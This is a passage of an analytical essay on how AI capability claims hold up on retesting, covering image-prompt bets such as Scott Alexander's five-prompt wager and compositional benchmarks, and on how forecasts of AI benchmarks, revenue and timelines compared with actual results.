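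The full set of GPT-3 prompts shows how much the choice of prompts matters. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists 157 tests that Marcus and Davis ran with about 80 prompts. They ran nearly every prompt twice, once at a setting where GPT-3 always returned the continuation it rated most probable and once with some randomness. They had first tried the prompts on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones it answered sensibly, so every remaining prompt had already produced a bad answer once. Yet *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) counts 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Almost half of the tests succeeded without a new generation of model, although the game may have used a different version or different settings. Marcus and Davis kept no record of the prompts they dropped, and they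 call the totals "essentially meaningless".

Davis then compared the old and new versions of GPT-3 on the whole set of prompts. According to Marcus, the new version gave fewer absurd answers and corrected some old ones, but it also got some prompts wrong that the old version had got right. Overall, it improved far less than the result on six prompts had suggested.

In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2024) gave ChatGPT prompts that he and Marcus had first given to DALL-E 2 in 2022, such as a rabbit with four ears. ChatGPT had three chances at each prompt, and Davis described the mistake after each failure. It kept drawing rabbits with two ears, and it failed 11 of the 17 prompts. Davis (2025), in a paper of the same title, repeated all 17 eight months later. ChatGPT failed only four, all among the earlier 11, so this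 time no earlier success turned into a failure. The remaining wrong pictures were mostly closer to what he had asked for. Because Davis repeated the successes as well as the failures, this is stronger evidence of improvement than Alexander's six prompts.

### The bet on five pictures

Alexander's bet with Vitor was also a retest, but they agreed the terms in advance. In June 2022 they chose five prompts that DALL-E 2 couldn't draw:

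- a woman in a library, shown in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder that holds a key in its mouth
- a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat, as an oil painting
- a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail, as digital art
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

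On 1 June 2025, the best image model available would generate ten pictures for each prompt. A prompt passed if at least one picture was correct in every detail, and Alexander would win $100 if at least three prompts passed. If the two bettors disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide.

Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, giving Google's Imagen passes for the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen would not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots. His readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labelling company Surge AI, asked his staff to judge the pictures. They accepted only the cat. The llama's bell looked more like a globe, the basketball was closer to orange than red, and the robot barely resembled a farmer. Alexander withdrew the claim. Although the terms of the bet were written down, he had counted three passes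 and Chen's staff counted one.

The later results come from Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, published on Alexander's blog in 2025.

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 (3 by Alexander's count) | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5, unconfirmed | Alexander |
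| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

The fourth result is unconfirmed because Alexander couldn't reach Chen. A post titled *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* scores that model more generously, with four passes from only four pictures per prompt. In June 2025 GPT-4o passed every prompt on the first attempt, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

The number of passes doesn't show how reliable each model was. Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, reports that DALL-E 3 got nine of its ten cat pictures right, two of its ten farmer pictures, and none for the other three prompts. The cat and the farmer each count as one pass, although a user who wanted the farmer would have had to throw away four out of five pictures.

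DALL-E 3 also needed only one more correct picture to win. Two of its astronaut pictures were close, so Chen asked people who hadn't seen the prompt to describe them. In the first, they saw a fox wearing lipstick but floating near the astronaut. In the second, the astronaut was holding the fox, but they took the red in its mouth for a tongue or a cherry. If each astronaut picture had a 5% chance of being correct, a batch of ten would have included a correct one 40% of the time. Another batch from the same model could easily have won the bet 17 months earlier.

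### Right about the outcome, wrong about the date

Forecasters had expected a win sooner. *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, opened in December 2022. Its 85 forecasters gave a 90% chance that an image model would win the bet in 2023 to Chen's satisfaction. Users of prediction markets gave 62%, according to Astral Codex Ten. The answer was no, and some of them were furious with Chen.

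Most of these forecasters were right that AI would overcome this weakness but wrong about when. The two beliefs need different probabilities. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that a model will pass within three years, and she thinks the chance is the same each year. That chance is then 63%, which leaves a 37% chance that no model will pass in the first year. A 90% probability for a single year is a much stronger claim, because the same assumption then implies a 99.9% probability within three years.

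The disputed claim about Imagen may have contributed to the error. A forecaster who accepted Alexander's score of three would have thought that models had already reached the threshold and that the only obstacle was the refusal to draw people. By Surge's marking, the models were two passes short. The lower score was the better starting point because the question named Chen as the judge.

DALL-E 3, the successor Alexander had expected to solve all of these problems, appeared within two years but passed only two of the five prompts. He won because the bet gave him three years. The winning model, GPT-4o, also had a different design. DALL-E 2 starts from random noise and refines the whole picture in steps, while GPT-4o generates the picture itself, piece by piece, much as it produces text. If five prompts are a fair test of a proper fix, the result refutes Vitor's view that such a fix would be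 about as hard as building a complete artificial intelligence. But it doesn't confirm that a larger model of the old design would have been enough.

### Published prompts and fresh ones

In his reply, Marcus mainly questions whether five prompts are a fair test. He accepts that Alexander won but thinks it was a bad bet, because developers can create training data for any problem that people have discussed in public, and the five prompts had been on a popular blog for three years. Marcus found new prompts that GPT-4o failed within a few minutes, such as the five figures on a stage, and half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour. Alexander also reported a failure in his victory post, where GPT-4o couldn't correctly draw a fox that wore lipstick, held a basketball, read a newspaper with a given headline and carried a raven with a key in its mouth.

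Though contamination is a real possibility, these failures aren't good evidence of it, because the new prompts were harder as well as less familiar. The stage has five figures, most with a body part or object that is wrong in a specified way, while the bet's prompts have two or three elements in plausible positions. Marcus also mentions a new prompt much closer to the bet's, for a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, and GPT-4o drew it correctly. This suggests the model had learned more than the five published prompts.

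A better test changes one thing at a time. In *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025) reused 75 prompts from earlier research on DALL-E 2, though they had to reword 25 of them to satisfy content rules. Each prompt described two things and one relation between them, such as a tiger chasing a rabbit. DALL-E 3 drew ten pictures for each prompt, and volunteers selected the ones that matched. DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2 on every relation tested. For "on", "near" and "in", its pictures were judged to match more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 40% for DALL-E 2.

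Fu and colleagues then swapped the two things in 30 of the prompts, so that, for example, a rabbit chased a tiger. The words and the number of objects stayed the same, but the scene became less likely. DALL-E 3 did significantly worse on the swapped prompts. The drop was large for "chasing", "on" and "in", but almost zero for "near" and "touching", where the swap doesn't change the meaning. On 60 further prompts that joined three things by two relations, most combinations got low scores. So DALL-E 3 had improved, but much less on unusual or more complicated scenes than the old prompts alone would suggest. Fu and colleagues think that the model does worse on scenes that are rare in its training data. Their evidence is thin, since the correlation between how likely a prompt's wording was and how well the pictures matched it was only 0.09.

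These records give a rough base rate for forecasting whether some later model will get a particular published prompt right. GPT-4 passed all 15 of the text prompts, GPT-4o passed the five in the bet, and ChatGPT drew 13 of Davis's 17 correctly. That is 33 of 37, or 89%, after about three years. This overstates progress, because DALL-E 2 had already got at least one of Davis's prompts right, Davis allowed three attempts with advice in between, and contamination may have helped throughout. A forecaster could reasonably start near 80% for a single prompt that critics have made famous, but has no reason to use that number for a whole ability, because the retests didn't measure one.

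### New failures in 2026, and two predictions for 2027

Marcus predicts that counterexamples like his will still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limits inherent in large language models. Image models have improved a good deal since he wrote that. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a picture by OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut, who is riding a pelican, which is riding a bicycle. The model placed every rider correctly but added an unrequested road sign. Four years earlier, Imagen had failed with only the horse and the astronaut.

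New failures were still easy to find that spring. In *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, Marcus found a bicycle diagram with the big rear gear labelled as a brake and a spoke label pointing at empty space. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher asks each new model for a spider with one particular leg missing. ChatGPT Images 2.0 came closest because it removed a leg, but it removed the wrong one, and attempts to correct the image produced a spider with five legs.

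In larger tests too, the best models meet most requirements but often miss one. On Abdoli and colleagues' 48 difficult prompts, which allowed partial credit, Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 84.8 out of 100 and FLUX.2 scored 82.3. One prompt described a mailbox shaped like a car, with an address on its sign. All four systems wrote the address correctly, but two drew an ordinary mailbox on wheels. The prompts were captions from an existing collection of photographs, so contamination is possible here too. *CAST* (2026) reports that FLUX.2-dev, an open model in the FLUX.2 series, came close to full marks on only 150 of the 800 prompts in GenEval 2.

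Marcus's prediction therefore looks likely to come true, but we would learn little from that about how good the models are by then. If a model draws 95% of fresh prompts correctly, someone who tries 30 of them has a 79% chance of seeing at least one failure. For an even chance of seeing none, the model would have to get about 98% right. Finding six failures in 30 attempts, closer to what Marcus managed in 2025, would require a failure rate of about 20%. Failures could be called "easy to find" at either 5% or 20%, although the second model fails four times as often.

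Marcus's complaint in *Image generation* is that a user can often get the right picture by adjusting the prompt, but can't rely on the system to interpret any given prompt correctly. A forecast could test this directly by requiring a certain success rate on prompts written after the model's release.

Marcus has made a more definite bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, from December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Some are things ordinary adults can do, such as following the plot of a new film. Others require expert work, such as writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases. Three are to produce Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, with little or no human involvement. A panel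 of judges will decide, and using a separate specialised system for each task would not count.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. On those stakes alone, Brundage would need to be at least 91% sure of winning to expect to break even. The odds reflect Brundage's confidence, and both men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. Each has also promised to donate his own stake even if he wins, in that case to a charity he chooses himself.

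Brundage can win only if AI fails at most two of the ten tasks, so it must do at least one of the three prize-level ones. If AI has a 30% chance of doing each of these three and a 95% chance of doing each of the other seven, all independently, Brundage has about a 52% chance of winning. Someone can therefore be very optimistic about most of the list and still be unsure about the bet. In early 2025, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. On a related question, forecasters gave a 99% chance that an AI would be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030.

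The bet is still open. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes a prediction by Marcus that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. If he was right, the best single system was then at least four tasks short of the eight Brundage needs. That gap could close quickly, because several tasks draw on the same skills and one better system might solve a few at once. But the judges have wide discretion and may take months to decide whether a screenplay is good enough for an Oscar.

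### What a fair retest needs

Retests matter partly because people continue to cite published failures that are out of date. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), the language researcher Samuel Bowman describes papers that present the failures of older or weaker models as limits of the best current ones. One example is a 2017 study in which adding an irrelevant sentence to a text misled systems that answered questions about it. Researchers continued to cite the result as if it still described the field after newer models had become much harder to mislead in this way. Bowman worries that such claims damage researchers' credibility and leave people unprepared for what later systems can do. Claims about image models can go out of date even faster. By August 2025, it would have been wrong to cite Davis's two-eared rabbits as a current weakness of ChatGPT, although the test was only nine months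 old.

A fair retest uses every prompt in the original set, including those the old model got right. If the old model is still available, the tester should run it again alongside the new one. That would remove the illusion Davis described, because both models would have the same chance of a lucky or unlucky result.

The tester also needs fresh variants that are as hard as the originals. Marcus, in *What scaling does and doesn’t buy you*, tried this informally when he changed the details of the four-eared rabbit before giving it to Google's Nano Banana. The tester can check whether the variants are equally hard by running the old model on both sets. Suppose it gets 40% on each, and the new model gets 85% on the originals and 60% on the variants. The new model has gained 45 points on the published prompts but only 20 on the variants, which it could not have seen, so a forecaster interested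 in the ability should use the 20-point gain.

Each model should try each prompt several times, and the tester should report the share of successes as well as whether any attempt succeeded. Ten attempts were enough to show a difference between DALL-E 3's success rates on the cat and farmer prompts. People should answer the same questions too, because a prompt that confuses a model may also confuse a person. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports giving Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. One child is a small sample, but nobody else in the exchange had collected a human score.

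A retest report should give the exact model version, the date and the settings. Davis uses the name ChatGPT-4o in both his reports, but OpenAI replaced the system's image generator between the two. A reader who saw only the name might wrongly conclude that the same model had learned to draw rabbits with four ears.

The marking needs checking as well, especially if a program does it. *EPIC* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5.5 rechecked 227 pictures that GenEval's original automatic marker had rejected, and rated 190 of them (84%) as satisfying the prompt. The audit covered only rejected pictures, so it could not find any that the marker had wrongly passed. Estimating the error in the total score would require checking a random sample of both passed and rejected pictures.

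## Forecasts of AI abilities compared with what happened

People have predicted AI abilities from present performance and from general progress, and some of those predictions can now be checked. If one method has usually predicted slower or faster progress than occurred, a forecaster who uses it should correct for that.

### Forecasts tied to the abilities of their day

Erdil collects four influential accounts that he thinks assumed later AI would resemble the AI of the time. The oldest is a 2013 paper by Frey and Osborne on how easily computers could take over different jobs. He quotes their claim that what computers can do ultimately depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. They therefore expected computers to do best where people can define and measure success.

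Deep learning has made the first part of that claim outdated, since nobody wrote rules for how a language model should answer a question. The second part has held up better, because clearly defined tasks still suit AI. Erdil points out that they now do so for a different reason, which is that a clear measure of success makes reinforcement learning easier.

In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table in the *Harvard Business Review* of what AI could and couldn't do. Erdil notes that it omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics. The table described AI in 2016 and made no prediction about these abilities, so it wasn't wrong about them, but anyone who had used it to guess what AI would be doing in 2025 would have missed most of the important abilities.

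The third account, named "prediction machines" after a book, was that AI is a technology that lowers the cost of prediction. Erdil thinks generative AI overturned it. A defender could reply that language models learn by predicting the next word, so the book was right about the mechanism. But few readers who expected cheaper prediction would have concluded that AI would soon write software, and the account was little help in forecasting particular abilities.

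In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could affect 20% of American work, measured by wages, and automation would be worth the cost for 23% of that, or 4.6% of all work. Automation would cut the labour cost of these tasks by 30%, and labour is half of their total cost, so the total cost would fall by 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives 0.7%. Erdil converts the 15% saving into a productivity gain of 17.6% (1/0.85 − 1) and gets 0.8%.

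Nobody can judge Acemoglu's forecast until 2034. Erdil objects that its inputs describe "LLMs, but better", whereas he expects AI to learn many tasks it can't do at all today. The estimate that automation would be worthwhile for 23% of the work AI could affect comes from a study of computer vision. Because the forecast multiplies its inputs, moderate changes to them can change the result a lot. If AI could affect half of all work and automation were worthwhile for half of that, the same savings would give a productivity gain of 3.75%, more than five times Acemoglu's figure.

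Erdil chose these accounts to illustrate a mistake, so they can't show how often reasoning from present performance fails. Driverless cars could illustrate the opposite mistake. Two older forecasts that Erdil mentions are still unresolved. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts what fraction of the distance to human-level ability the field had covered in 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that getting there would take a century or longer. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil compared the brain's computing power with the growth in computers' power and predicted human-level AI in 2029.

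### The MATH forecasts

MATH is a benchmark of competition problems for strong secondary-school students. When it appeared in 2021, the best model solved about 7% of them, while computer science undergraduates solved between 40% and 90%. Its creators wrote that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that, if this continued, they expected substantial progress to require better algorithms.

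In the same year Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor whose group had made the benchmark, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score as of 30 June 2022. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper report on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the forecasters expected about 13% and thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model reached 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, they expected 57% and the best model reached 68%.

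The 50.3% came from Minerva, a model that Google published on 30 June itself. The previous best was about 7%, so the 13% forecast would have been too high if the contest had ended a day earlier. The timing explains only part of the error, because the same forecasters expected a score of just over 50% in 2025, three years after Minerva reached it.

Steinhardt's contest also covered two computer vision benchmarks. Models did somewhat better than the forecasters expected at recognising actions in short videos, but worse than expected on pictures that someone had deliberately altered to mislead them.

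Steinhardt had thought in 2021 that the Hypermind forecast for MATH was too high. The one-year forecasts he published in July 2022 were much better. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, and the MMLU result fell at his 66th. He had listed changes that might raise the MATH score, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how many points each would add. Most of them happened, although he forgot that larger models would also learn from more data.

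The scores of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU were near the middle of the forecast, which is encouraging, but two results are a weak test. Someone who knew nothing and gave every score from 0 to 100 the same probability would have had them at the 70th and 86th percentiles, which are not extreme either. A good forecast also has to be narrow enough to be useful.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, ranks the Metaculus crowd alongside Steinhardt as the best calibrated in this experiment. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. A longer-running Metaculus question, *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (Barnett, 2021), asked for the best score by the start of 2025. The crowd's last forecast was 95% and the answer was 94.8%, but this result is less informative because people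 could revise their forecasts until the question closed.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on the topics, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, mostly outside AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to four AI outcomes that did occur. QuALITY, which appears in the table, is a test of understanding long texts.

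| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own fields were almost exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The participants were also not cautious about new technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

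The institute also compared people's forecasts with two simple rules. One predicts no change, which is a crude form of reasoning from present performance, and the other extends the current trend, which is a crude form of reasoning from general progress. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

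The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, such as the use of weapons, that didn't happen. It would do badly on a benchmark where scores are rising quickly. The trend rule is harder to beat on AI benchmarks, and a forecaster who departs from the trend should be able to say why.

### The 2025 survey

By the end of 2024, people who followed AI closely had seen these surprises. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, then asked its readers to forecast 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI reports that half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were far more optimistic about AI's abilities than most people. The table compares their median forecasts with the 2021 forecasts for MATH and MMLU. The last column shows the actual rise divided by the expected rise, so a figure above 1 means forecasters underestimated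 the rise.

| Question | Start | Forecast | Outcome | Actual rise ÷ forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 7.5 |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 44% | 57% | 68% | 1.8 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer), 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research), 2025 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
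| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Yearly revenue of three AI developers, 2025 | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.3 |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem, 2025 | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

The benchmark forecasts were much closer to the actual results than those of 2021, though the FrontierMath result overstates the forecasters' foresight. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath. Anyone who answered after that had already seen more than half of the rise that the median forecast implied.

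The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen participants gave and found two likely reasons. Some participants called the test hard without extrapolating from earlier scores. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous. The second mistake was about what developers would publish rather than what AI can do, but it matters for any forecast that depends on a published result.

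SWE-bench Verified is the one benchmark where forecasters predicted higher scores than models achieved. Several argued that scores rise quickly once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its curve, and that developers were training for this one. Epoch AI accepts both arguments and finds the shortfall puzzling. It estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, so it doubted that these had held scores near 80%. OpenAI's later audit implies that at least 16% are faulty, so the forecasters may have judged the models correctly but underestimated how much faulty problems would limit scores.

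Participants who expected human-level machines before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, but they were no more accurate than the others. Cotra, who finished third in the survey, reports in a post on Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath but underestimated revenue, predicting only $17 billion. She had expected benchmark scores to rise quickly and practical value to lag.

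The revenue question started from an outdated figure. Many participants assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, so the forecast would have been at most $19 billion even with the correct figure of about $6.4 billion for the end of 2024. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold.

### Everyday tasks in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters, but many of the panel's forecasts are too long-range to score. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert put artificial general intelligence at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

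Cotra's list for 2026 is easier to check. In January she named five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones she gave about a 20% chance. Her review in Planned Obsolescence (2026) gives the tasks' status as of 13 August.

| Area | Task given about 80% | Status | Task given about 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
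| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Making games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a ten-hour game as good as an admired one | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 olympiad | Done | Write a paper good enough for a top journal | Disputed |

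Cotra concludes that AI is reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. She bases this more on how easily AI passed some of the tests than on how many it passed. Several systems got full marks at the olympiad, for instance. Her probabilities imply that AI would do about five of the ten tasks by the end of December (80% of five plus 20% of five), or about three by mid-August if successes were spread evenly over the year. She counts two clear successes, one probable and one disputed, so the count alone doesn't show faster progress than she predicted.

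The disputed prediction, about AI writing a paper, shows how much resolution criteria affect whether a forecast counts as correct. By August AI systems had proved or disproved more than a dozen open conjectures, and the results had been formally checked. But several people told Cotra that the systems couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper unaided. She thinks AI had met the prediction "in spirit", because she had the mathematics in mind. A forecaster who was thinking of the writing would count the same evidence as a failure.

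The birthday party is puzzling because every part of the job seems within reach of current systems, yet Cotra couldn't find a documented case of one doing the whole thing. Perhaps nobody has bothered to set it up and pay for it. She asked Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol to help with the scoring, and they disagreed on this item. Fable thought it had probably happened without anyone reporting it. Cotra also warns that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI.

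### Forecasts that ran too fast

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI systems that automate coding and then AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group graded the scenario's claims about 2025 that were precise enough to check. It found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

At that pace, an event that the scenario places 21 months after publication, in January 2027, would instead come 32 months after publication (21/0.65), in December 2027. The 65% figure depends on how the graders combined their results. They averaged over categories because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. The median over individual predictions was 84%, which would delay the same event only to May 2027.

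Results differ widely by category. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the graders count 74.5% as the best actual score. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a more generous outside review, credits Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% in September and calls the prediction remarkably close. The gap between the two scores probably comes from whether a model may make several attempts and submit the best one.

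A pace of 65% doesn't make *AI 2027* a failed forecast in the way that the forecast of 13% on MATH was. Its co-author Eli Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began to write, so Kokotajlo thought there was about a 50% chance of something slower. A detailed story also needs one date for each event, however uncertain those dates are.

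The group's forecasts have since moved later, during 2025, and then earlier, in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecasts forward much further in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

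Their reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts the AI-driven part of the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The estimate is very uncertain, since METR wouldn't be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. It also measures something different from the benchmarks and revenues behind the 65%, so the two grades don't show that progress moved from behind the scenario to ahead of it in nine months.

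Heads of AI companies have also given dates. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the industry was six to twelve months from AI that handles most software engineering from start to finish, which means between July 2026 and January 2027. The share of code that AI writes can't show by itself whether the forecast is right, because engineers also decide what to build, review changes and keep systems running. That share is also hard to determine. Observer quotes the head of Claude Code as saying in January that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code, while the company's own figure for May was over 80% of merged code.

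Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns this into a testable claim and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true. It credits the company for making a prediction at all, but says it would have been better to include intermediate predictions that could be proven wrong sooner.

The most recent comparison of different groups is more favourable to company leaders. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. What leaders said would happen in six months tended to take six to eighteen. That error may matter little to someone deciding whether to take AI seriously, but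 it matters a lot when a forecast gives a date. If the true wait is equally likely to be anything from six to eighteen months, an event predicted within six months will almost never happen on time and has only a 50% chance of happening within a year.

### Errors by type of outcome

Forecasters' errors have varied with the kind of outcome, so a forecaster should check the record for the kind she is predicting. The longest record is for benchmark scores. Forecasts for 2022 were far too low on MATH and moderately low on MMLU. Forecasts for 2025 were much closer, with some too high and others too low.

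AI's achievements in mathematics have surprised people more consistently. Experts had given AI less than a 10% chance of winning Olympiad gold by the time it did, and Cotra thinks AI is further ahead of her predictions in mathematics than in any other area. Mathematical answers are easy to check, so these achievements are a poor guide to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

For more ordinary abilities, the best early evidence comes from Katja Grace's surveys for the research group AI Impacts, as described in Planned Obsolescence. In 2016 she asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach a long list of milestones. Their forecasts were reasonably good overall, but robotics and game-playing advanced more slowly than they expected, and language and programming more quickly. When she asked again in mid-2022, the researchers expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay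 or answer simple factual questions better than an expert, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months.

Cotra's list shows a similar division ten years later, although games are now on the faster side. The ability to do work that consists of producing text or code arrived early, while the wedding task requires a system to deal with many people over months and recover from its mistakes. A forecaster who expects a weakness of the second type to be overcome as quickly as the weakness on MATH was is using the wrong reference class.

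Use in the economy is harder to treat as one category. Forecasters underestimated 2025 revenue by about half, yet some consumer products disappointed that year. Observer describes weak demand for AI web browsers and underwhelming results from a checkout feature that OpenAI tested with Walmart. High revenue shows that customers find enough tasks worth paying for, but not that AI has overcome any particular weakness.

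Forecasters have tended to overestimate how quickly society would respond. The 2025 participants expected more than three times as much public concern about technology as there was. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander praises the five-year forecast that Kokotajlo, his co-author on *AI 2027*, published in 2021. The misses he lists include AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than Kokotajlo predicted, and an expected wave of AI propaganda that did not arrive.

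### Many questions, one fast period

Forecasters' past underestimates of AI are weaker evidence for raising every estimate than their number suggests, because many of the dozens of questions in the record are about the same systems in the same few years. Suppose ten benchmark questions cover one year, and each forecast is a fair median, with an even chance that the result is higher. If the results were independent, the chance that all ten would be higher is 1 in 1,024. But if they all depend on whether one new training method works, that chance is 1 in 2, so ten underestimates would be about as surprising as one.

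In the 2022 tournament, experts gave each of the four AI outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, each group's probabilities can be multiplied, and the experts' probability for all four together was about 65 times the superforecasters'. That would be overwhelming evidence that experts understand AI better. But all four outcomes depended on rapid progress in language models. If that progress decided them all, they count as roughly one question, and a ratio of two to four on one question is a reason to trust the experts somewhat more but is far from proof that they understand AI better.

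Measuring errors in points also exaggerates the bias. The best score on a benchmark can't fall, so a forecast of 12.7% on MATH, from a start of 6.9%, could be at most 5.8 points too high but up to 87.3 points too low. Even a forecaster whose medians were too low only half the time would tend to make larger errors on the low side, and so appear too cautious on average. A fairer check is to count how often results exceed the forecaster's median and how often they exceed the 95th percentile.

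Forecast errors haven't been consistent enough to justify a fixed correction. On MMLU, the real gain was 1.8 times the forecast gain. Scaling up the gain forecast for SWE-bench Verified in 2025 by the same ratio would have raised the predicted score from 88% to over 100%. The results on MATH are more useful because they show that forecasters' ranges can be too narrow. Forecasters gave almost no chance to a result that occurred, although few people had yet tried to improve models on that benchmark.

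A forecaster can correct for this by giving large jumps more probability, which lowers her score only slightly when no jump occurs. Logarithmic scoring, a standard rule, grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Under this rule, raising the probability of a surprisingly high score from 2% to 15% improves her average result as long as such surprises occur more than about 7% of the time.

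## Proofs of limits, and weaknesses that have lasted

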